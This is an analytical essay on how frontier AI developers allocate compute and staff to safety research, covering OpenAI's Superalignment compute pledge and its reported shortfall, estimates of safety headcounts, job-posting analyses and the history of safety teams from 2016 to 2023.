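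### How a share can fall while the chips increase

The invented company's safety team kept all its chips while its share of the company's compute halved. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of 209,000 H100s at the end of 2024, so its compute grew almost sixfold in 2025. With that much growth, a safety team whose share halved would still end the year with almost three times as much compute.

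Suppose that safety's share of research compute fell from 12 percent (an invented figure) to 6 percent during that year, and that research got half of all compute throughout. Safety research would still have grown from about 12,500 H100s to about 36,000, nearly three times as many. Even with the highest plausible estimate for 2024 and the lowest for 2025, it would have grown from about 18,000 to about 25,000.

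Over the same year, compute for capabilities work would have grown sixfold, from about 92,000 H100s to about 560,000. The safety team could have done more experiments than before, but its compute would have grown too slowly for anyone who thinks safety research has to keep up with capabilities.

More compute for safety does not always mean more safety experiments. Much safety research studies a developer's newest models, which tend to need more compute to train and run. If each experiment takes three times as much compute as it did the year before, a team with three times the chips can run only as many experiments as before.

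### Whether chips or people limit the work

More chips would help a safety team that has plenty of ideas but lacks the compute to test them, whereas a team whose chips sit idle while its researchers write code needs more people, or AI agents that can write the code.

The best recent evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. From August to October 2026, it studied Anthropic using internal data and interviews with staff. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to AI.

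Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this gives AI too much credit. Researchers think of ideas and write the code, and compute runs the tests, so each is only as useful as the other allows. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. If AI doubles what the researchers can do and nothing else changes, progress is 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. But the company now has twice as many ideas ready to test, which gives it a strong reason to double its research compute too. Doubling compute speeds up progress by a further factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37, making it twice as fast overall. On a logarithmic scale, 55 percent of the gain comes from labour and 45 percent from compute. Applying this split to METR's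 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the speedup to AI itself and 36 percent to compute.

Some of the staff METR interviewed described a change of this kind. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes one researcher as being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Another described being able to "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked. If agents have made code easy to produce, a fixed supply of chips limits researchers more than it used to.

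METR expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the following twelve months. Tadepalli accepts this, arguing that Anthropic can give research more compute. But the company would have to buy the extra chips or take them from model training or customers, and both become more expensive as the quantity grows. Tadepalli's calculation assumes that each additional chip costs the same, which he concedes is probably false. If the price rises steeply, a company will add less compute, and more of the speedup is due to AI.

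According to the same summary, Tadepalli said he would be "shocked" if frontier developers didn't agonise over the division of compute every month. That is plausible given the cost of the chips, but it is an outsider's inference. It also doesn't show which team gets the chips when a safety team and a product team both want them.

These interviews and formulas concern Anthropic's research as a whole, and safety research may be different. If Greenblatt's formula held for safety research, and Anthropic doubled safety's share of research compute from 6 to 12 percent without hiring anyone, safety research output would rise by 37 percent. Anthropic believes that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, which might mean that the exponent on compute is smaller for safety research. With an exponent of 0.2 instead of 0.45, the same doubling would raise output by only 15 percent,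 and hiring would be the better way to increase it.

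## OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute

Three years before Anthropic published its 6 percent figure, OpenAI promised a much larger share. On 5 July 2023 it announced a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to control superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team and wrote the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023).

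OpenAI worded the promise in two ways. It wrote in the opening paragraph of its announcement that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", and further down that it was dedicating the 20 percent "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". Neither version includes a number of chips or a schedule.

### What the wording covered

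"Secured to date" excludes any compute OpenAI bought after July 2023. A few weeks after the announcement, Leike said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the phrase covered all the compute OpenAI could already use, plus everything it had placed purchase orders for. The total was therefore larger than the compute running that summer, but Leike didn't say by how much.

Leike told Wiblin that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", although "this effort" sounds like the new team. For example, his team might develop a method, and another team that was better at large-scale work might then use much of the compute to apply it. This fits the announcement, in which OpenAI expected many teams to contribute.

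The purpose was still narrower than safety in general. OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to what it already did to make models like ChatGPT safer. Leike made the same distinction in Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), another podcast interview. The old alignment team had worked partly on current models and partly on problems that future models would bring. Superalignment took over the work on future models, while the work on current models had moved to other teams and probably occupied more than a hundred people.

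Much of the public heard a simpler and bigger promise. The South China Morning Post reported that the project would take a fifth of OpenAI's compute, and Wiblin introduced his interview in much the same way. Leike himself tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

One of Wiblin's listeners noticed the limit and asked whether OpenAI was increasing its investment in capabilities much faster than its investment in alignment. Leike replied that the right comparison was with OpenAI's previous spending on alignment, which the pledge would far more than triple. That may well have been true, but it didn't answer the question.

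### The refused requests and the end of the team

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in mid-May 2024, when the team was ten months old. Leike wrote on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 remaining members. The company said it had moved them into its broader research arm (Holmes, *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*). This might have brought their work closer to the newest models, but it also left no separate team whose compute anyone could compare with the promise.

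Leike had also complained that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Four days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, reported that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, according to about six people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI set its compute budgets every quarter, and the team's budget was far below 20 percent. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

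In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But one of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage started. Five of them said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back after a staff revolt. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, so the team lost its only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. If so, the fight over Altman can't have caused the shortage, though it may have made it worse.

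The Superalignment team got only 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, according to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. They spoke to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz for *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, an April 2026 New Yorker investigation. A researcher on the team added that most of this compute was on the oldest cluster, "with the worst chips". When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point, because the commitment had never been realistic. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage on the team's compute in *OpenAI #16*. The investigation drew on more than 100 interviews, according to a summary in Tom's Guide, *‘Almost a sociopathic lack of concern’*.

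The age of the chips could matter as much as their number. If each old chip did a third as much work as each of the others, a team whose old chips made up 2 percent of the total would have had only about 0.7 percent of the computing power. The passage doesn't make clear whether the 1 to 2 percent refers to the number of chips or to computing power.

At the end of 2023, 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute equaled roughly 1,000 to 2,000 H100s, or 40 to 80 for each of 25 researchers. Twenty percent would have been about 21,000, or more than 800 each. It is hard to see how 25 people could have used that much from the start, and Leike told Wiblin that no alignment method was yet ready to run at scale. He expected the team to need the most compute later, when it had built an AI system that could do alignment research and wanted to run many copies of it. A slow start would have been reasonable, but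 the team was asking for more chips than it had, and OpenAI refused.

The evidence for the shortfall is good but incomplete. Fortune's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. The team was so small that the same people may have talked to The New Yorker, so the two investigations may not be independent. Neither magazine published records of who used which chips. But Leike complained under his own name, and OpenAI didn't claim in its public replies in 2024 that the team had received 20 percent.

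### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had replied to Leike on social media, thanking him and calling for safety work that would "match the stakes of each new model". Kahn describes them as wanting much more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theoretical work about future ones. OpenAI hadn't promised the compute for that kind of testing.

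In July 2024, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to Altman asking whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. They asked him to describe the steps if so, and to give the actual percentage if not.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company was upholding the commitment. He described it as a promise to devote at least 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 to AI safety over several years. He said OpenAI had always meant the compute for safety efforts across the company, not only for one team. In his answer on this point, he didn't say how much compute any of those efforts had received.

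Altman's version, which he posted on 1 August 2024, was broader still. He described the commitment as at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" for safety work throughout the company, according to Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*. This wording leaves out "secured to date", so a reader would naturally take it to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute.

Kwon was right that the pledge was never for one team alone, since Leike had told Wiblin the same thing a year earlier. But "safety efforts" covers much more than superintelligence alignment. It could include misuse monitoring, content moderation and training ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests, all of which OpenAI would need to do anyway. In 2023, OpenAI had described its safety work on current models as separate from its new work on superintelligence alignment.

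The change also makes the New Yorker figure harder to use against OpenAI, because the Superalignment team could have had 1 or 2 percent of the compute while all safety work together had 20 percent. But the team probably got nearly all the compute that went to the purpose OpenAI originally named. Leike had said that his team did basically all the work on future problems that the old alignment team used to do, and there is no sign that another team was running the Superalignment team's methods at scale.

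OpenAI did dispute one thing in the New Yorker passage, the researchers' belief that it was keeping its better hardware for work that made money.

### What 20 percent could mean

One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20 percent. It could have been 20 percent in each of the four years, or 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

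The confusion comes partly from the word "compute", which can mean chips or the work that chips do. If OpenAI promised a fifth of its chips for four years, its alignment researchers should have had those chips the whole time. If it promised a fifth of a fixed number of chip-hours, such as a block of cloud computing it had already paid for, they could use that share only once, at whatever pace OpenAI chose.

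Suppose the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and that the company's total compute was 100 units in the first year of the pledge and then tripled every year. Tripling is a cautious assumption. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) reports that the power capacity of OpenAI's compute tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that computing power grew faster, about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more with the same electricity.

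| What alignment gets | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total compute, in units | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| A fifth of all compute as it grows | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 units (20%) |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 units (2%) |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 units (0.5%) |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 20 units (0.5%) |

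The second row roughly matches what the newspapers reported and what Altman's 2024 post suggests. The third is a fifth of the 2023 chips for four years, and the last two are a fifth of a single year's computing. The largest amount is 40 times the smallest, though people could call any of them "20 percent of OpenAI's compute".

Faster growth would shrink the later figures further. If total compute quadrupled every year, 20 units would be 0.3 percent of the total in the fourth year.

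Counting compute on order as "secured" would raise these figures. If OpenAI had 100 units running in July 2023 and another 100 on order, a fifth of its secured compute would be 40 units a year. That would be 40 percent of all the compute running in the first year, 13 percent in the second and 1.5 percent in the fourth. Because the first-year share would be so large, OpenAI could reasonably have waited for deliveries before providing all 40 units.

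On these assumptions, the 1 to 2 percent that the New Yorker's sources described is 1 to 2 units in the first year, well below both 20 and 5 units. It fits only the last row, in which OpenAI uses most of the compute at the end.

The four years last until July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the promise in its narrowest sense. OpenAI's compute has grown so much since 2023 that, even if alignment had received nothing in the first three years, 20 units would take only 0.7 percent of the fourth year's compute. Eighty units would take 3 percent, which is about the share Anthropic's safety research used in July 2026 if half of Anthropic's compute went to research.

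But compute is less useful when it arrives late. The team aimed to solve the problem before superintelligence arrived, and a team that can't run its experiments in the first year has less to build on in the second. Some of the researchers may also have stayed because of the promise. Leike told Farrow and Marantz that it was "a pretty effective retention tool".

### Promises without a number

Most of the industry's safety pledges set no numerical target. In July 2023, the same month as the Superalignment announcement, OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed to test models before release, invest in cybersecurity, and prioritize research on the risks AI poses to society, but the commitments did not specify how many people should work on that research.

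The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are more specific about procedure than about resources. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, to define what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. The companies agreed only to assign "sufficient" resources, and each decides what is sufficient.

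A vague commitment on resources can still do some good if the rest of the document is specific. An outsider can check whether a company has published a framework, and a company that follows one will have to pay for the tests in it. How much it pays will depend on how difficult the tests are.

*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord on safety practices in September 2026. But no frontier developer besides OpenAI is known to have publicly promised a set fraction of its compute for safety. The others have little reason to do so, because OpenAI has been criticized more for missing its target than they have for never setting one.

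### What would make a promise checkable

The Superalignment pledge could have been much clearer without being much longer. For example, OpenAI could have written, "In every quarter from July 2023 to June 2027, OpenAI will make available to research on aligning superintelligence at least 20 percent of the chip-hours, converted to H100s, from the chips it had in use or on order on 1 July 2023." This wording specifies the total, the purpose and the schedule. Converting to H100s would stop the company from filling the quota with its worst chips.

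The wording "make available" is deliberate. If OpenAI had promised that researchers would *use* a fifth of the chips, a team without enough good experiments would have had to waste some of them. But availability is harder to verify than use, because a company can say that the chips were there and nobody wanted them. Checking that claim would require the company to keep a record of requests and refusals. According to Kahn's sources, such a record would have shown the problem within months.

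Even under this version, safety's share of the total could shrink as OpenAI grew. To promise a steady share, a company has to tie it to current compute, for example 10 percent of each quarter's research compute. That commits more compute as the company grows, so executives who can't foresee their needs in three years may sensibly promise a smaller percentage. For anyone who wants safety research to keep pace with capabilities, 5 percent of a growing total soon becomes more valuable than 20 percent of a fixed one. In the example above, it would provide 200 units over the four years, compared with 80.

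A promise can also depend on how capable the models become. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, by the pseudonymous writer ptd (2026), proposes that companies commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169. With this kind of trigger, companies don't have to guess when dangerous models will arrive. They would still have to define "safety" and "compute" in advance. Otherwise, a company could meet the target by broadening its definition of safety and narrowing its definition of compute.

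Someone also has to report the result of a pledge, but this one made nobody responsible for reporting on the compute. When Filan asked what would happen if the team didn't solve the problem in four years, Leike said OpenAI would have to tell the public. Leike left OpenAI with more than three of those years remaining.

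## Counting the people who work on safety

Most counts of safety staff come from outsiders, who can read a developer's staff page but can't see how it uses its chips. These counts differ widely. In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an unsigned summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI), or 3.4 percent.

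Six months earlier, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) had listed 85 technical safety researchers at the first three of those companies, plus 20 people working on governance. It didn't list xAI. McAleese's total of 105 is little more than a quarter of Olson's. Hiring can explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from whom each of them counted, since McAleese estimated that technical safety staff worldwide grew by only 21 percent a year.

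### How outsiders count

Counts of safety staff usually start with a company's team pages and its employees' professional profiles. McAleese looked at both for each organisation, along with its research and the people associated with that research. His final number was "an intuitive guess based on this information".

Counts based on profiles miss people who have no profile or don't mention their team on it. "Member of technical staff", a common title at these companies, could describe someone on any team. Safety staff on product teams are especially easy to miss, because their profiles usually name the product. Counts can also include too many people, because some have left without updating their profiles and some titles use "safety" broadly. For example, someone who mostly works on making a chatbot more pleasant to use may reasonably call it safety work.

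Paper authorship is better evidence that a person did some safety research, but an author list doesn't show how much time each person spent on it. An engineer who helped with one experiment appears beside a colleague who spent a year on the project, and some authors may be visitors or work at a university. Counting every name therefore overstates the number of full-time equivalents. It also misses anyone whose work the company keeps secret, and nearly everyone who runs safeguards, since they seldom write papers.

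Company statements avoid most of these problems because a company knows who works for it, but the company also decides what counts as safety. For example, Jan Leike's 2023 figure of more than a hundred people at OpenAI covered only work on current models. It left out the much smaller Superalignment team, which did research on future, more dangerous systems.

Current and former staff can say who was doing the work. In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left. A former colleague is well placed to know who has left a small group, but may not know about replacements hired later or similar work elsewhere in the company, and so could easily undercount the remaining safety staff. Current employees may overcount them if they want their employer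 to look responsible.

A company's reputation can also distort a count. Anthropic describes itself as a safety company, so a careless count could include all its staff. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, a small project that collects job openings at AI safety organisations, keeps Anthropic's job board separate because most of the roles there aren't safety work.

### The latest estimates for each developer

The next table gives the most recent figures from these two counts, together with two looser ones that Mentat added.

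| Developer | Estimated safety staff | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 technical | September 2025 | McAleese's guess from team pages, profiles and research |
| Google DeepMind | 30 technical, 10 governance | September 2025 | The same; a commenter put the safety team at more than 40 |
| OpenAI | 15 technical, 10 governance | September 2025 | The same |
| OpenAI | About 200, kind of work unspecified | 2026 | Mentat, without a source |
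| Meta | 5 technical | September 2025 | McAleese, for the alignment and safety group in its superintelligence division |
| SpaceXAI | 2 or 3 | 2026 | Mentat, without a source |
| Four developers together (not Meta) | 373 | March 2026 | Olson, method not known |

The two OpenAI figures differ by a factor of 13 if governance staff are left out. Both could be roughly right, since 15 is plausible for a small core of alignment researchers and 200 for everyone who trains models to refuse dangerous requests, tests them before release or looks for misuse. But Mentat doesn't say which jobs the 200 covers, and it warns that Olson's total may combine alignment research, red-teaming, trust and safety, and policy.

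SpaceXAI's figure is so small that one departure would change it by a third or more. It is also second-hand, so it is weak evidence of the exact number and somewhat better evidence that the team was tiny. If it is right, companies vary very widely around the 3.4 percent average.

Neither count covers the main Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot, though McAleese's list includes a research group at Peking University and two Chinese governance bodies. Job advertisements might help fill the gap. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Ho, 2026) used them to infer the companies' strategies.

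To turn these numbers into shares, you need the total staff at the same date, because the companies are growing. One source is the Epoch AI database described in *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025). Anthropic had around 3,000 employees in May 2026, according to Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart in The Information. Dividing McAleese's 40 by 3,000 gives 1.3 percent, but the 40 is from eight months earlier, when the company was much smaller.

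*Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (华尔街见闻, 2026), a Chinese account of a study that Anthropic published in October 2026, reports that the company had tripled in size over the past year. If it had at least 3,000 employees by then, it had at least 1,000 a year earlier, and the 40 safety researchers McAleese guessed it had were at most about 4 percent of its staff. If there were actually twice as many, they were at most about 8 percent.

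The staff totals also cover different kinds of work. Google's existing sales force sells Google DeepMind's models (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*), while OpenAI and Anthropic employ their own salespeople. If 1,500 of the invented company's 5,000 staff were in sales and moved to a parent company, its 150 safety researchers would rise from 3 percent of staff to 4.3 percent, although nobody had changed jobs. Hiring data labellers directly has the opposite effect, because it adds to a company's staff and so lowers its safety share. In March 2026, xAI was advertising 27 roles for people to produce or label training data, work that other developers tend to outsource.

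### How many people work on safety worldwide

McAleese tried to measure the whole field, and the company figures were a small part of that. He estimated that 604 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025, at 67 active organisations, and that about 500 more worked on non-technical AI safety, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. The version on the Effective Altruism Forum has slightly different totals, 620 and 489, but the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the guesses.

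Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together account for 90 of the 604, or 15 percent. The UK government's AI Security Institute is the largest employer on the technical list, with 50. That would be surprising if the list were complete, and a commenter told McAleese that the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind looked too small.

He replied that he had counted teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, partly by estimating from the companies' research agendas how many people the work would need. He accepted that he might have underestimated companies that had grown so quickly, and that his method could miss many staff who work on safety some of the time. If 200 Anthropic engineers each spent a fifth of their time on it, they would add 40 full-time equivalents and double his figure for the company.

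His non-technical list has the same weakness. It gives OpenAI and Google DeepMind ten people each and has no entry for Anthropic, which has a team studying the effects of AI on society. Both lists leave out staff who run safeguards, mostly by design. The staff of a small charity that does only safety research are much easier to count than a safety team inside a company with thousands of employees, so a method based on public information will tend to understate the developers' share of the field.

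Another commenter noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had risen since his 2022 analysis. The commenter argued that if McAleese kept finding people who had been working on safety for years, the true current total might also be 50 to 100 percent higher than his estimate, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical staff.

McAleese's higher totals for past years are weaker evidence than they seem that his current count is too low. He had added organisations, which does suggest an undercount, but he had also changed how he estimated staff for earlier years. In his earlier model, each organisation started with one person and added staff steadily. In the new one, each has its present staff from the year it was founded, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers as early as 2010. This second change raises the old totals without implying that anyone is missing today.

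The worldwide total depends a good deal on how the companies' staff are counted. Replacing McAleese's 85 technical staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with Olson's 373 would raise the total from 604 to about 890, and the developers' share from 15 percent to 42 percent. Some of Olson's 373 surely do work that McAleese meant to leave out, so the true figures are probably somewhere in between. The big developers could therefore employ anywhere from a small minority of the world's technical safety researchers to close to half.

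### Safety's share of job openings

Job advertisements are a more systematic source than profiles, because a company publishes them all in one place and describes the work in each. In an analysis for Epoch AI in early March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson sorted several developers' open roles by type of work. At Anthropic, 12 percent of openings were in research and 31 percent were in sales and related work. At OpenAI, the shares were 7 percent and 28 percent.

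They had no separate category for safety, but their figures give an upper limit. If they counted safety research jobs as research, those jobs made up at most 12 percent of Anthropic's openings and 7 percent of OpenAI's, and would have reached those shares only if the companies were hiring no other researchers. The next table shows the results under some less extreme assumptions.

| Part of research openings that is safety research | Share of all Anthropic openings | Share of all OpenAI openings |
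|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| A quarter | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| Half | 6.0% | 3.5% |

OpenAI's 21 chip-design roles were 3 percent of its openings at the time, so it had roughly 700 openings in total. A share of 0.7 percent would be about 5 openings, and 3.5 percent would be about 25.

A broader definition gives a much larger share. *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, an anonymous analysis of job descriptions collected in May 2026, put 58 OpenAI openings under "Trust & Safety". It also counted 195 sales openings, or 29 percent of the total, which implies about 670 openings in all and a trust and safety share of almost 9 percent. The analysis doesn't explain how it sorted the roles, but Denain and Hutcheson's percentages imply only about 50 research openings of all kinds in March, so many of the 58 were probably jobs in safeguards or content moderation.

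A better figure could come from Epoch AI's daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings, which ran to 25 November 2026 at its latest update. Whoever does the count needs a written rule for coding the advertisements, and a reasonable one would go by the duties described:

- Code an opening as safety research if most of the work is on alignment, interpretability or testing for dangerous capabilities.
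- Code it as safeguards if most of the work is detecting or blocking misuse of models, or monitoring AI agents.
- Code everything else as other, including the security of the company's ordinary software.
- Divide each of the first two groups by all openings on the same day, and publish the list of coded advertisements so that others can check it.

The number of jobs counted as safety work depends heavily on the classification rule, as ten OpenAI advertisements show. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a job tracker, lists the roles that had been open longest at the company on 21 August 2026. "Researcher, Alignment" is clearly safety research. "Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training" probably is too, though it could be called product work if the job is mostly teaching ChatGPT to refuse bad requests. "Software Engineer, Integrity Foundations" may belong under safeguards, and "Security Engineer,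 Application Security" goes under other. The remaining six, such as "Data Engineer", have no obvious connection to safety. Depending on these decisions, one to three of the ten roles are safety work, or four if security counts. The ten oldest advertisements aren't a fair sample of OpenAI's 749 openings, so these fractions aren't estimates for the company.

People now tend to use AI models to sort hundreds of job advertisements, but the models make their own mistakes. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* reports that Claude labelled many private companies as NGOs. The analyst switched to simple rules based on words in the organisations' names, which left many of the smaller organisations uncategorised.

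*Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter post, used Claude to analyse job openings at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It found the most safety roles at Anthropic and reported that OpenAI's alignment team wasn't hiring publicly. The report about OpenAI seems inconsistent with FirstIn's record of an alignment advertisement that had been open for two years. Claude may have missed the advertisement, or OpenAI may have taken it down temporarily and restored it under the old date. Outsiders can't tell which, because there is no published list of the coded advertisements.

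### From openings to staff

Job openings are evidence of the staff a company wants to hire. Denain and Hutcheson warn that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing, or might not exist yet. One advertisement for a research engineer might lead to no hires, one hire or ten.

OpenAI's old job advertisements illustrate the problem. The one for robustness and safety training had been open for 3.2 years. FirstIn suggests that a role stays open that long because the standard is very high, the pay is wrong or nobody accepts, which would mean the team is short of staff. OpenAI may instead be using a single standing advertisement to hire many people, one after another, in which case the team may have grown steadily for three years. The advertisement alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

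Even a perfect count of new hires would show safety's share of existing staff only if safety had always had the same share of hiring and safety staff left at the same rate as everyone else. But when a company grows fast, hiring soon determines the share. If a company triples in a year and nobody leaves, two-thirds of its staff are new. If safety had 5 percent of the original staff and 2 percent of the new hires, it would end the year with 3 percent (a third of 5 plus two-thirds of 2). If the company grew by only a tenth, safety would still have 4.7 percent. Openings at Anthropic are therefore a better guide to its future safety share than they would be at a company that hardly grows.

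Job advertisements can also show which dangers a company expects. Axios' *Help wanted* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic was looking for specialists in particular kinds of catastrophic harm, at salaries in the mid-to-upper $200,000s. A spokesperson said the company regularly hires experts in sensitive fields to stress-test its models before release, and that the job titles name the exact harm to attract the right candidates. OpenAI was offering up to $445,000 in base salary for someone to study biological and chemical risks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s job ads read like a threat assessment*. Such salaries are good evidence that the companies want these people, but a job with an alarming title gets far more press attention than an ordinary opening on an alignment team.

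### Staff who direct AI agents

A headcount also measures less of the work than it used to. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents directed by Anthropic's employees worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. That figure excludes agents that run entirely on their own, according to 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn).

This changes safety's share of the work only if some teams use agents more than others. Suppose the invented company's 150 safety researchers each direct nine hours of agent work for every hour of their own, and its other 1,350 researchers direct six. Safety would have 10 percent of the researchers but almost 14 percent of the combined human and agent hours. Something like this may be happening at Anthropic, where safety's share of the compute for AI-led research seems to have been about twice its share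 of all research compute.

Adding agents' hours to researchers' hours is crude, because the two are not worth the same. People still have to decide what the agents should do and check the results. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck, and that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. If safety research needs more careful checking than other work, the number of people working on it could matter more than the number of agents.

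Anthropic could settle much of this for its own staff by reporting the size of its safety teams from the records its researchers used for the employment study: internal employment records, data on the use of AI tools, surveys and calendars. But the measurements that Anthropic proposed in September 2026 for tracking AI development don't include the number of people who work on safety.

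## How safety's share changed from 2016 to 2026

No frontier developer has published a yearly count of its safety staff. Anyone who wants the history has to piece it together from hiring announcements, blog posts and interviews with former employees. These often give the number of safety researchers or the size of the company, but not both.

### The first safety researchers

OpenAI announced in August 2016 that it had hired Dario Amodei, a main author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper about accidents in machine-learning systems. Paul Christiano, who later developed RLHF there, became a full-time employee around January 2017. By then the company had 45 people, according to OpenAI's *Team update*, which doesn't give the number working on safety. Two safety researchers would have been about 4 percent of the staff, and six about 13 percent.

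In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017), a charitable funder, recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director joined OpenAI's board and helped oversee its safety and governance work. The grant was for general support, so its size doesn't show how many safety researchers OpenAI employed.

DeepMind also had a small safety team in these years, but there seems to be no dated count of it before 2023. The writer Benjamin Todd estimates that there were about 30 technical AI safety researchers worldwide in 2017. If that is right, OpenAI and DeepMind had fewer than 30 between them, since some worked at universities and non-profits.

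### The departures that founded Anthropic

In December 2020, OpenAI announced that Amodei, by then its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues to start a new project, which became Anthropic in 2021 (OpenAI, 2020). His sister Daniela, OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, also left (Nolan, 2025, *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*).

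Most of OpenAI's alignment researchers did not go to Anthropic. OpenAI's main alignment group had seven members at the time of the split, not counting interpretability researchers. In 2022, four still worked at OpenAI and none worked at Anthropic. The split hurt OpenAI's interpretability work much more. Chris Olah, who had led that work, co-founded Anthropic, and most of OpenAI's interpretability research stopped.

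Counting departures by team name still understates what OpenAI lost, because many of the people who left cared about safety but worked in engineering or on capabilities, as Amodei did when he helped build GPT-3. The departures may have changed OpenAI's priorities more than its safety headcount.

### Counts from 2022 and 2023

An employee's rough count in 2022 put OpenAI at 100 capabilities researchers, 30 alignment researchers and 15 policy researchers. Researchers were around half of the organisation, so it had roughly 290 people. Alignment researchers were therefore about 10 percent of the staff and 21 percent of the researchers.

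In March 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, estimated how many people worked on alignment at three developers in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. OpenAI had about 7 people on "scalable alignment" out of about 400 staff. DeepMind had perhaps 10 to 20 out of more than 1,000, though he said he didn't have good numbers for it. He wrote that Anthropic was "doing the best of them all", with 20 to 30 people on alignment and interpretability out of somewhat more than 100.

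He also compared about 300 alignment researchers worldwide with 100,000 machine learning researchers, a ratio of roughly 1 to 300. The 300 was someone else's estimate, which he thought was generous. The 100,000 was his own guess, based on the 30,000 people who attended a single conference in 2021.

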